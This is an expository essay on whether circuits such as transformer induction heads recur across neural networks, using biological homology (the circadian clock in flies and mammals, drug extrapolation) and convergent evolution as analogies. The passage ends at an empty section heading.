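# Homology and convergent evolution as warrants for expecting circuits to recur across neural networks

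## Circuits, induction heads and the question of recurrence

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. The work is slow, so they study a few networks in detail and hope that their findings hold for others. Sometimes they find a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out a computation a person can describe. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

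Biologists generalize from a few studied organisms in a similar way, for two standard reasons. Related species inherit traits from a common ancestor (homology), so biologists can expect a four-chambered heart in a mammal they have never dissected. Distantly related species also evolve similar solutions to similar problems (convergent evolution), as with the similar outlines of sharks and dolphins. Whether either reason applies to neural networks depends on why the same circuit turns up in more than one of them.

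### Networks, tokens and attention heads

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. A single number, the seed, determines the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four ingredients: the architecture, which is the fixed layout of the computation; the data; the task, meaning the objective that training optimizes; and the learning rule, which here includes the starting weights. When two networks turn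 out alike inside, these are the obvious places to look for the cause.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They predict the next token by giving a score to every token in their vocabulary. Most are transformers, which keep a list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the text. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, anything an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

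Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. Each layer has several. A head uses its weights to compute three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query $q_t$ at position $t$ and the key $k_s$ at position $s$ determine how much the head reads from $s$ when it updates $t$:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

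Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The head "attends" to a position when the fraction there is large. It averages the values, weighted by these fractions, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves.

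*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation. The nodes are components such as heads, or features (internal patterns that correspond to a concept), and the edges are the flow of information between nodes. In a transformer, a circuit might be two heads and the path between them.

### The induction circuit

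Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic first described the induction circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied toy transformers with at most two layers, whose layers contained only attention heads.

*Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) illustrates the circuit's purpose with the text "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can continue it with "Smith" because its weights already associate "Doctor" with common surnames. If the surname is instead the invented "Gigamuru", which appeared in no training text, the weights hold no such association and the one-layer model fails, though any human reader would succeed.

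If "Doctor" (A) and "Gigamuru" (B) are each treated as a single token, the text has the form A B … A, and a two-layer model can correctly predict that B comes next.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies across the identity of the token there. At B it writes a record that amounts to "preceded by A". It does the same everywhere else, so the word after B receives the record "preceded by B".
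2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final A, and the query encodes "A". It computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head left behind. The key at B therefore encodes "A" as well, the two match, and most of the head's attention falls on B.
3. The head's value at B encodes the identity of B itself. The head adds this to the residual stream at the final A, which raises the score of B as the next token.

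Induction heads rely on a shifted key. Let $x_s$ be the vector for the token at position $s$. In a first-layer head, the score between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ has the form $x_t^{\top} W x_s$, so it depends on the tokens at those two positions. In an induction head it has the form $x_t^{\top} W x_{s-1}$, so it depends on the current token and the token before position $s$. If $W$ gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token, which holds the token to predict. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of their induction heads and found matrices of this kind. They also ran the model on repeated blocks of random tokens, where ordinary facts about language could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

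Less than three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned that test into a definition. An induction head is any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the score of the token it attends to (copying).

The definition covers only behavior, and more than one arrangement of weights can satisfy it. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Two models with different mechanisms can therefore both have induction heads, but whether they have the same circuit depends on how finely one describes it.

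### How widely the heads occur

Olsson and colleagues then looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, using snapshots taken over the course of each one's training. The set included small models with one to six layers, some of them attention-only, and a "full-scale" series that ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Every ordinary model with two or more layers developed induction heads abruptly, within the first few billion tokens of training. The ordinary one-layer models never developed them, which is consistent with the mechanism, since a single layer has no earlier head to shift the keys. The team also built modified models in which a head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, and in these a single layer was enough for induction heads to form.

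Researchers have continued to find induction heads since the 2022 survey, which reached 13 billion parameters. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports an induction score of 0.94 out of a possible 1 for the strongest of the 208 attention heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), small networks trained on a synthetic matching task form previous-token heads in one layer and induction heads in the next, whether they use the architecture of GPT-2 or of Meta's Llama 3.

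Researchers disagree more about how much induction heads matter than about whether they exist. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They offered strong causal evidence for small attention-only models but mostly correlations for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks specified by ten worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, disabling only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

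Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's error late in a text with its error early on. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in their mid-sized and larger models, though the gap narrowed with scale. Still, their results show that a circuit can recur across models while its contribution to a given ability changes, and they take this as evidence against strong versions of the idea that networks resemble one another inside.

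### The universality hypothesis

That idea is older than induction heads. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks reached nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers paired units from different networks by how closely their activity correlated over a large set of images. Some units had matches with correlations close to 1, while the best match for others was only about 0.3. They concluded that a core of features forms in every network, while rarer features form in some networks but not others.

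Li and colleagues called this convergent learning, but the name suggests more than their experiment showed. Their networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, so the experiment shows that some features recur across random seeds, but not whether they would recur if anything else changed.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made the bolder claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the universality hypothesis, now usually stated for networks trained on similar tasks. Their examples also came from image networks. Units that respond to curves at particular orientations appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different architectures, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects. Olah and colleagues acknowledged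 that this evidence was anecdotal. They wrote that a proper demonstration would have to show that the same features form, not merely correlated ones, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

Research strategy in interpretability depends heavily on whether circuits recur across networks. Olah and colleagues asked whether anyone would seriously study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones if every species had a completely unrelated body plan. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features and look up the features of each new network in it. If universality is mostly false, they have to pick a handful of socially important models, study each from scratch and "hope they stop changing every year." Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others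 do not.

Six years later, Barez and colleagues still list universality among the field's unproven hypotheses. They find better support for recurring algorithms than for matching internal representations. They warn that if only the algorithms recur, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

### Why sightings are not enough

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the difficulty as a sampling problem. Researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 need some basis for saying which other language models probably have it. Pollsters can describe the population they sample, but nobody has a comparable description of the population of language models or knows what a representative sample of it would look like.

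Trott asks for a warrant, meaning a reason that entitles someone to infer from the cases they have studied to cases they have not. A long list of sightings does not supply one. Someone who finds the same rose in thirty-four gardens cannot say much about the thirty-fifth until they learn why the others have it. If the gardeners all bought from one nursery, they need to find out where the next gardener shops, but if the rose thrives in the local soil, they need to find out what the soil in the next garden is like.

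Olsson and colleagues' survey gives good evidence that induction heads recur but very little about why. One company trained all the models, each in a single run, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. All were transformers that predicted text. When the researchers retrained the small models only on books, the heads formed as before, so the exact mixture of text does not seem to be critical. But books also repeat names and phrases, so the experiment does not show whether repetition in the data produces the heads.

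Trott thinks induction heads are unusually good candidates for generalization, partly because keeping track of earlier sequences is such a natural way to predict the next token. This warrant is plausible, but others lead to different predictions. If the transformer architecture is enough to produce induction heads, a transformer trained on data without repetition should still have them, but it should not if the heads form because repetition makes copying useful. Evidence about what attention layers tend to form does not apply to a language model without attention heads, but the task itself gives some reason to expect that another mechanism in the model will do the same job.

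*Copy-Paste Language Models* reports on transformers with an added component dedicated to copying from the context. In one test, these copied better than ordinary models of the same size, although they had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Both kinds of model had attention layers and predicted text, so those two facts alone do not determine how many induction heads a network will contain. The number also depends on whether another component already does the copying.

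The other result comes from *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which tracks individual heads through the training of models with 3 billion parameters. Some of these models gained layers during training by copying existing ones. At the end of training, most of their strongest induction heads were descended from early induction heads that had been copied into new layers. Someone who saw only the finished model might mistake them for a dozen heads that had developed independently.

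## Homology: generalizing from common descent

Induction heads in copied layers resemble the originals because they descend from them. Biologists rely on the same kind of similarity, called homology, when they generalize a finding from fruit flies to mice or from mice to people. This inference depends on what the two species inherited from their common ancestor, and biologists have often generalized a trait correctly but been wrong about the mechanism behind it.

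### What makes two traits the same

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form ..." The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, illustrates the idea with bird wings. Penguins swim with their wings, hummingbirds fly with theirs, and kiwis do neither, yet all three have the same organ.

Owen wrote before Darwin published his theory, which explained why different animals have the same parts. Birds, for example, have wings because they inherited them, probably from a small dinosaur. The taxic account of homology turns this explanation into a definition. Two traits in two lineages are homologous if the lineages' most recent common ancestor also had the trait. Otherwise, the similarity is a homoplasy. The last common ancestor of bats and birds had ordinary front legs, so their forelimbs are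 homologous but their wings are homoplastic. One therefore has to specify the trait before asking whether two animals share it by descent.

Under the taxic definition, a trait shared by two species is homologous if their common ancestor had it. Currie imagines that the hummingbird and vulture lineages both lost their wings and then evolved them again. Their wings would still count as homologous because the common ancestor had wings, even though neither bird would have inherited them from it. Inheritance matters for generalizing because it is the reason to expect the trait in the next descendant we examine.

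The developmental account starts from the fact that a child inherits genes and other resources and grows a hand from them, rather than inheriting the hand itself. Two traits are homologous on this account if they grow from the same inherited resources. This covers some cases that the taxic account misses, such as a person's left and right hands, or the fingers of one hand. Biologists call these serial homologues. They seem to be the same organ repeated, but there was no ancestral species in which the left and right hands diverged.

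The taxic account and a strict developmental account classify the fingers of newts differently. In most four-limbed vertebrates, including mice, the embryo's hand begins as a paddle, and the cells between the future fingers die. In newts and salamanders those cells survive, and the fingers separate because they grow out at different rates. Ereshefsky (2012), in *Homology thinking*, reports the biologist Brian Hall's view that the fingers are still homologous and that the newts' method is a later change. The fingers are also homologous on the taxic account, since newts and mice share an ancestor with digits. A strict developmental account classifies them as different traits because different processes build them.

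Ereshefsky thinks the conflict is milder than it looks. Günter Wagner, the best-known defender of the developmental account, came to accept that a developmental module (a semi-independent package of gene interactions that reliably builds a trait) can stay the same module while some of its parts change. He also came to require historical continuity between the instances. Even if this reconciles the two accounts, the newt case limits what anyone can infer from homology. A biologist who had studied only mice could correctly predict that newts have fingers but would be wrong about how they form.

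Currie favors a proposal by the philosopher Aaron Novick that accommodates both accounts. Novick starts with a thin notion of homology, on which a homology is roughly a character that follows lines of descent. A character is a feature that can take different states, with some series of changes leading from one state to another. The gap between a cat's molars and its front teeth is a character, because a carnivore's jaw can have the gap or lack it. Descent is any relation that produces the branching patterns that biologists reconstruct as family trees.

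The genealogical notion of homology lacks the detail needed to apply it until someone specifies the local mechanism of inheritance. Cells copy genes directly, using each strand of DNA as a template for a new one. Kittens do not get copies of their mother's teeth but grow their own from the resources they inherit. Genes and teeth therefore change at different rates and in different ways. Novick sees the developmental account as the account of this local mechanism for body parts, so it does not compete with the genealogical one.

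The thin notion of homology does not mention cells or organisms, so it allows for homologous circuits in neural networks. Whether they exist depends on whether something passes circuits from one network to another, and how faithfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that artificial networks share no evolutionary history with animals, which is a problem for using them as stand-ins for brains. Two networks could still share a history with each other.

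### From relatives to ancestor, and from ancestor to target

Currie calls inference from homology "phylogenetic inference". If one lineage has a trait, and the trait is of a kind that it and a related lineage probably both inherited, then the related lineage probably has it too. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, break this reasoning into two steps, using the colossal squid as their example.

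The colossal squid weighs about half a ton and lives in deep, cold water, where it is nearly impossible to study directly. The biologists Rosa and Seibel doubted that it was the fast, aggressive hunter its size and enormous beak suggest. They wanted to know how much food it needs, which depends on its metabolic rate. Nobody had a live one to measure, but Rosa and Seibel had metabolic measurements for smaller members of its family, the Cranchiidae, which biologists can catch.

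1. From relatives to ancestor. If the accessible members of the family share a type of metabolism, their common ancestor probably had it.
2. From ancestor to target. The colossal squid descends from the same ancestor, so it has probably kept that metabolism.

Rosa and Seibel also used a general model of how metabolism changes with body size to scale the estimate up. They concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than the other top predators in its waters, and that it probably floats and waits for prey to come within reach of its hooks. They inferred this hunting style from the food requirement by comparing the squid with high-speed hunters, whether or not those were close relatives. This step is a convergent inference, which relies on a shared way of life.

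The inference from relatives to ancestor fails if the studied relatives are unusual, or if they evolved the trait independently of one another. The inference from ancestor to target fails if the trait has since changed in the target's lineage. Currie says that a trait gives a high-fidelity signal when biologists have good reason to think that similarities in it come from common inheritance, and a poor one when the trait changes easily.

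A toy model shows how quickly the signal can fade. Suppose that a trait has two possible states and switches between them at random, at a rate $\mu$ per million years, and that two species split $t$ million years ago. The probability that they are in the same state today is

$$P(\text{same}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + e^{-4\mu t}\right)$$

The exponent contains a 4 partly because a change on either branch can break the match. If the trait switches about once per billion years and the species split 50 million years ago, the probability that they match is 91%. If it switches about once every 50 million years, the probability is 51%, and studying one species gives almost no evidence about the other. Levy and Currie's rule of thumb for telling slow-changing traits from fast-changing ones is that the more basic a mechanism is to an animal's physiology or development, the less likely evolution is to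 have changed it.

Philosophers such as Elliott Sober have asked what entitles anyone to assume that similar things have a common cause, since similarities can arise in many ways. Levy and Currie answer that evolutionary theory justifies the assumption in biology. Organisms pass on the traits that matter to heredity with high fidelity, so biologists should expect related species to match until something changes them. In their view, this makes phylogenetic inference specific to biology, or nearly so.

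### Model organisms as specimens

Biologists do most of their detailed work on a few model organisms, such as fruit flies, mice and the bacterium *E. coli*. Levy and Currie argue that these organisms are not models in the sense that physicists and economists use the word.

Their example of an ordinary model comes from the mathematician Vito Volterra. Fishing in the Adriatic nearly stopped during the First World War, and afterwards a marine biologist noticed that predators made up a larger share of the fish population than before. Volterra wrote two equations, one for predators and one for prey, in which more predators meant slower growth for the prey and more prey meant faster growth for the predators. In the equations, fishing hurts the predators and helps the prey, so a halt to fishing does the reverse. Volterra built this system himself, and it applies to the Adriatic only if the two share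 the right features, so anyone who uses it has to compare them.

Biologists treat the fruit fly, a sexually reproducing animal taken from the wild, as a specimen of the class they want to learn about. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and colleagues worked out basic rules of heredity in flies and took them to hold for moths, pigeons, cats, rabbits and several plants. Levy and Currie argue that shared ancestry justified this extrapolation without a feature-by-feature comparison of a fly's heredity with a cat's.

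Biologists can also have reasons other than ancestry to treat a specimen as representative. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how nerve cells fire by studying the giant nerve fiber of a squid. They suggested that the same mechanism might operate elsewhere because sodium and potassium had similar effects on excitable tissue from frogs, crustaceans, cuttlefish, mammalian hearts and algae. Levy and Currie call this circumstantial evidence. A broad similarity across many species makes it more likely that a detailed finding in one of them holds for the rest. Biologists often combine such evidence with ancestry.

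Levy and Currie set aside a third practice, in which biologists find something in a fly and then look for it directly in a mouse. The finding in the fly helps them decide what to look for, but they don't infer anything about the mouse from the fly alone.

Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli object that an account based on ancestry ignores how scientists work with model organisms. Scientists breed standardized strains, build databases and share methods, and all of this affects which results can be applied elsewhere. Levy and Currie agree that research communities matter, but the objection mostly doesn't affect their narrower claim about what justifies extrapolating from one species to another. A good database of fly genes would not justify conclusions about mice if flies and mice were unrelated.

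### The circadian clock, from flies to mammals

The daily clock in animal cells is a good test of the inference because biologists assumed that a detailed mechanism found in one species also existed in another, then checked it piece by piece. *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel 2009) traces this research, starting with the first mutant flies.

Fruit flies emerge from their pupae around dawn, and they do so even in constant darkness, so they must have an internal clock. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer exposed flies to chemicals that cause mutations and found mutants whose daily cycles were shorter than normal, longer than normal or absent. All three mutations were in one gene, which they named *period*, or *per*.

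By 1990 other researchers had proposed a feedback loop to explain the rhythm. The cell makes PER protein from the *per* gene. PER accumulates, enters the nucleus and shuts down its own gene. Then the PER breaks down, and once little is left the gene switches on again. One round takes about 24 hours. But PER has no part that can attach to DNA, so it had to be working through other proteins. In 1994 researchers found one of these, TIM, the product of the *timeless* gene. PER and TIM have to pair up before they can enter the nucleus.

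Researchers next found a gene called *Clock* by studying a mutant mouse with a faulty rhythm. The CLOCK protein pairs with another called BMAL1, and the pair switches on the mouse's *Per* genes and also attaches to the control region of the fly's *per* gene. Fly researchers then searched for fly versions of both proteins and found them. Meanwhile, others had found the mammalian versions of *per*. Mice have three, and the first one that researchers compared with the fly's produces a protein about 44% identical to the fly protein.

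At this point, inferences from common descent had held up very well. Flies and mammals have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, yet both had a loop in which PER represses its own gene, and the same pair of activators drove the loop in both.

The other components did not match between flies and mammals. Researchers found a mammalian gene that resembled *timeless*, and its protein could pair with PER. But its level did not rise and fall over the day in constant conditions, and light raised it, whereas light lowers TIM in flies. Flies also have a protein called CRY that senses blue light and resets the clock by causing the destruction of TIM. Researchers expected mammalian CRY to do the same. Some early evidence supported this, since CRY was present in the retina and mice without one form of it failed to adjust to light.

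The same mice also had unusually long daily cycles in total darkness, which the loss of a light sensor should not cause. The researchers tried to explain this away, but in 1999 another group showed that mice without either form of CRY lose their rhythm completely in the dark. Experiments in cells showed that CRY shuts down the CLOCK–BMAL1 pair. In mammals, CRY is part of the clock itself and has the role that TIM has in flies.

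That raised the question of what resets the clock in mammals. Biologists had recently discovered a light-sensitive protein, melanopsin, in the pigment cells of frogs, and then in the mammalian retina. Mice without melanopsin adjust to light less well, and mice that lack both melanopsin and working rods and cones do not adjust at all.

| Job in the clock | Fruit fly | Mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on the *per* genes | CLK with CYC (the fly's BMAL1) | CLOCK with BMAL1 |
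| Represses the *per* genes | PER with TIM | PER with CRY |
| Resets the clock by light | CRY | Melanopsin, with rods and cones |

Bechtel concludes that the assumption of conservation is useful even when it is wrong. When a familiar component turns out to have a new job, researchers know to ask what now does its old job and what happened to the component it displaced. The search for melanopsin began with such a question.

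By Levy and Currie's standards, though, much of this work was guided search, since researchers used the fly to decide where to look in the mouse. Someone describing the mammalian clock from the fly alone would have been right about the loop, PER and the two activators, but wrong about TIM and CRY. Expecting the mouse to match the fly also encouraged researchers to discount the first sign that mammalian CRY was doing something else.

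### An unusual specimen

Bechtel describes CRY as having taken over TIM's role in mammals, but later work on other insects suggests that the change happened in the flies. Beer and Helfrich-Förster (2020), in *Model and Non-model Insects in Chronobiology*, compare the clock genes of eight insects, including a mosquito, a butterfly, a cricket and a cockroach. Only the fruit fly lacks the mammalian type of CRY. The honey bee has neither the fly's *timeless* gene nor its light-sensing CRY, and its PER pairs with the mammalian type, as it does in mammals. When researchers suppressed *timeless* in crickets, the insects kept their daily rhythm.

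*Contribution of cryptochromes and photolyases for insect life under sunlight* (2023) describes the loss of the mammalian type of cryptochrome as recent, and flies with only the light-sensing type as exceptions in the animal kingdom. The black soldier fly, which belongs to the same large group as the fruit fly, seems to have kept the mammalian type. According to *The Circadian Clock in Lepidoptera* (2021), the ancestral insect clock probably had both types, and different lineages later lost one or the other. A study of crickets, *cryptochrome genes form an oscillatory loop independent of the per/tim loop* (2017), likewise suggests that the ancestral insect clock resembled the mammalian one.

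If mammals kept the older arrangement, the inference failed at the step from relatives to ancestor. Biologists had studied one lineage in detail and assumed that its clock was the ancestral one. Studying a bee, a cricket and a butterfly would have shown them that PER's partner varies among insects and that the mammalian type of CRY is the more common partner.

Some of the matching parts also work differently. CLK and CYC switch genes on as a pair in both groups, but in most animals CYC (BMAL1) contains the activating region, and its level cycles over the day. In the fruit fly and its close relatives, CLK contains the activating region, and its level cycles instead. Checking only whether mammals have both proteins would miss this difference.

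### What mammalian TIM does

When Bechtel wrote, the role of TIM in mammals was undecided. In 2003, researchers had found that slices of rodent brain lost their daily rhythm when the gene was blocked, and concluded that mammalian TIM was a functional counterpart of fly TIM.

Part of the confusion came from the gene's name. Before the ancestors of insects and vertebrates split, one gene was duplicated into two, now called *timeless* and *timeout*. Genes that diverged through duplication are called paralogs, and genes that diverged because a species split are called orthologs. *Light Entrained Rhythmic Gene Expression in the Sea Anemone Nematostella vectensis* (2010) reports both genes in insects and in a sea urchin, but only *timeout* in vertebrates, whose lineage lost *timeless*. Biologists have often called vertebrate *timeout* "Timeless," probably because they described it before they knew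 there were two genes. The mammalian gene called "Timeless" is therefore an ortholog of the fly's *timeout* but only a paralog of the fly's clock gene, *timeless*.

Mammalian TIM works mainly in DNA replication. *The TIMELESS effort for timely DNA replication and protection* (2023) describes it as part of a complex that protects DNA while a cell copies it. *Two fork protection complexes at the replication fork play distinct roles* (2026) identifies controlling the copying speed as TIM's best-described role at the copying site.

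Mammalian TIMELESS (TIM) probably influences the circadian clock without being one of its central parts. Engelen, Janssens and colleagues (2013), in *Mammalian TIMELESS Is Involved in Period Determination and DNA Damage-Dependent Phase Advancing*, argued that it helps to set the length of the cycle. Kurien, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *TIMELESS mutation alters phase responsiveness and causes advanced sleep phase*, found a mutation in the human gene that makes people fall asleep and wake unusually early. Mice with a mutated *Tim* gene responded abnormally to light but had cycles of normal length, while embryonic mouse cells with the mutation had shorter cycles. The team still called the role of mammalian TIM ambiguous. *The Chronological Trigger* (2025), a review, notes that researchers usually leave it out of the core mammalian clock.

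### How far descent can be trusted

The clock illustrates the most common objection to generalizing from descent: conservation is nearly always partial. Bechtel replies that biologists know this and assume conservation only until they find a difference. This reply works well for a biologist who can examine the mouse, but much less well for anyone who needs a prediction about a species that nobody can examine. Such a prediction should be specific only about what the species' relatives share. From what biologists now know about insects, they could predict with some confidence that an unstudied insect has a loop with PER in it, but they should be unsure what PER pairs with.

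Another objection is that biologists choose model organisms partly for convenience, because they are small, breed quickly and tolerate life in a laboratory. Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argued in 1997 that such species tend to lack features common in other organisms, such as complex life cycles and bodies that develop differently in different environments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, about nine million species are available to scientists, but the US National Institutes of Health had officially designated 13 model organisms by 2007. Interpretability researchers who study GPT-2 because it is small and public have a similar problem.

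Levy and Currie answer that biased sampling narrows a conclusion but doesn't invalidate it. A finding from species chosen for convenience may hold only for some lineages, and biologists can find out which ones by studying other species. Several biologists have proposed sampling more widely, or choosing species closely related to the established models. Studies of other insects showed where findings about the fruit fly's circadian clock held, several decades after the fly had become the standard case.

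Bacteria pose a deeper difficulty because they pass genes directly to one another, sometimes across species (horizontal gene transfer). A bacterium may carry a gene that its ancestors never had and that a close relative lacks. Some microbiologists argue that this undermines generalizations from *E. coli* to other single-celled organisms, and Levy and Currie agree that it poses a serious challenge. Biologists can still trace the gene's descent, but it no longer follows the family tree of the species. To predict which bacteria have the gene, they need to know which bacteria exchanged genes. The problem is much smaller for animals, which mostly inherit their genes from their parents.

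Some authors doubt that homology alone can ever justify a conclusion about what a drug will do to people. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues that shared ancestry best supports inferences about the components of a mechanism. It rarely supports claims about the outcome for the whole body, because the target organism may contain additional mechanisms that cancel or amplify the effect, a problem known as masking.

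In 2006, six volunteers received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, which activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated it well, and the part of their receptor that the antibody binds is identical to the human one. The volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, yet they suffered a violent immune reaction that damaged their organs. Inheritance had preserved the receptor almost perfectly, but a likely explanation for the different outcomes is that a type of cell that drove the reaction in humans carries CD28, while its counterpart in monkeys does not.

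The first statin nearly failed for the opposite reason. Statins lower blood cholesterol by inhibiting an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. When Akira Endo's team tested an early one in rats, it barely lowered their cholesterol, and the company largely abandoned it. Endo kept working and found that rats' livers respond by producing more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. The drug worked in dogs and monkeys. Rats are more closely related to humans than dogs are, so a biologist choosing between the two by ancestry alone would have relied on rats and wrongly expected the drug to fail in humans.

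These cases show that common ancestry alone is not enough to justify generalizing between species, so researchers supplement it in several ways. They can compare the parts of the mechanism that are most likely to differ, as Endo did. They can also test the same effect in many species that differ from one another in various ways. Early work on cholesterol and artery disease found an effect in rabbits that later held in several other species, though not in rats or dogs. Each species in which it held made it less likely that the effect depended on some peculiarity of rabbits. Some researchers also give mice human cells or tissues so that the mice share the feature they want to study.

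## Convergent evolution: generalizing from a shared problem

The comparison between the colossal squid and high-speed hunters relied on convergence, the independent origin of similar traits from different starting points. For example, North America and Asia have only distantly related groups of two-legged desert rodents, and cactuses and spurges, two separate plant families, both have prickly desert species. *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint* (Losos 2011) uses these examples to explain why biologists have long treated convergence as strong evidence of natural selection, since it is hard to think of another process that would produce such matches.

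A biologist who accepts that explanation has a reason to generalize that doesn't depend on shared ancestry. If desert life has led rodents to evolve two-legged movement more than once, it may also have done so in a desert nobody has surveyed.

### The inference, premise by premise

Currie calls this a convergent inference. It has three premises.

1. In some lineages a trait matches an environment. It does a useful job there, and it evolved because of that job.
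2. The target lineage lives in a similar environment.
3. Natural selection can reach the trait from the target's starting point.

If all three hold, the target probably has the trait. "Environment" here means everything outside the organism that affects its survival and reproduction, including climate, prey and predators.

Currie's formal definition contains only the first two premises. The third comes from his discussion of development, the process by which an embryo grows into an adult. Selection can act only on variants that development produces, so a trait that would be very useful may never appear.

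The first premise contains two claims, which Currie separates using the example of cat skulls. Cats strangle their prey by closing their jaws over its neck, and the gap between their molars and front teeth leaves room for the windpipe. The gap is therefore useful for strangling, but it may not have evolved for that purpose. If fossils showed that early cats had the gap but killed in some other way, the gap would still be useful for strangling, but biologists would have less reason to expect it in other animals that strangle their prey.

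Biologists also use the inference in reverse, from a trait to a way of life. Skulls with very long canine teeth evolved independently in unrelated groups of animals over more than 200 million years. According to Massive Science's *Sabre-toothed carnivores killed many types of prey in many ways*, scientists thought this shape was an adaptation to eating large animals and assumed that all the animals that had it hunted similarly, but researchers who analyzed jaw shape and bite force found evidence against that assumption.

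### Why no marsupial evolved a cat's skull

Marsupials, such as kangaroos and opossums, are a good test of convergent inference for biologists. They flourished in South America and Australia while those continents were isolated, and several groups became predators. Elsewhere, predators were also evolving among placental mammals, such as cats and dogs.

Currie describes how Goswami and colleagues plotted the skulls of both groups on two axes that summarize how mammal skulls vary. Dogs and cats form separate clusters. Several marsupials overlap with the dogs, and marsupial predators evolved a dog-like skull at least four times. No known marsupial overlaps with the cats.

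Inferences from dogs to marsupial predators would often have been right, but inferences from cats would always have been wrong. Researchers have proposed two explanations, both of which attribute the failure to the third premise. The first is that placental molars emerge at several points in the jaw, whereas marsupial molars emerge one at a time at a single point on each side and then shift along, which may leave less scope for specialized teeth. The second is that a newborn marsupial has to climb to its mother's pouch and grip tightly with its jaws, so its skull must develop early, which may limit how the skull can change later.

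Neither explanation is settled. It is also possible that no marsupial predator lived in a way that made a throat clamp worthwhile, in which case the second premise failed. Biologists cannot distinguish these possibilities from the missing skull alone. They also need to know how marsupial jaws develop and how extinct marsupials hunted.

### Making the inference stronger

Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, argues that convergences are central to confirming hypotheses about adaptation and suggests three methods for giving them more weight. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, a thesis on the same problem, recommends three strategies:

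- **Compare close relatives.** They share much of their development, so a trait that selection reached in one is more likely to be within reach of another. The conclusion then applies to a narrower group.
- **Add other kinds of evidence.** An engineering analysis or a fossil can support the adaptive explanation independently of the comparison.
- **Use many cases.** A match between trait and environment that holds across many lineages is less likely to reflect some peculiarity of one of them.

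Even a large number of cases can mislead if they share a cause other than the supposed adaptation. Losos gives the example of salamanders, whose number of toes depends partly on how many cells the embryo's limb bud contains. Species that evolved smaller bodies or larger cells have fewer cells there, and many of them independently went from five toes to four. If small bodies are useful in a certain habitat, four-toed salamanders will appear there repeatedly, even if having four toes doesn't help them.

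Losos therefore recommends testing directly whether the trait helps. In Trinidad, guppies are more colorful in stretches of stream without predators. The biologist John Endler moved guppies from pools with predators to pools without them, and the transplanted populations quickly evolved brighter colors. This is much better evidence than the original correlation because Endler changed the environment himself. Other tests have gone against the obvious explanation. Some salamanders with webbed feet can cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many others with webbed feet cannot.

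### Does the similarity go deeper than function?

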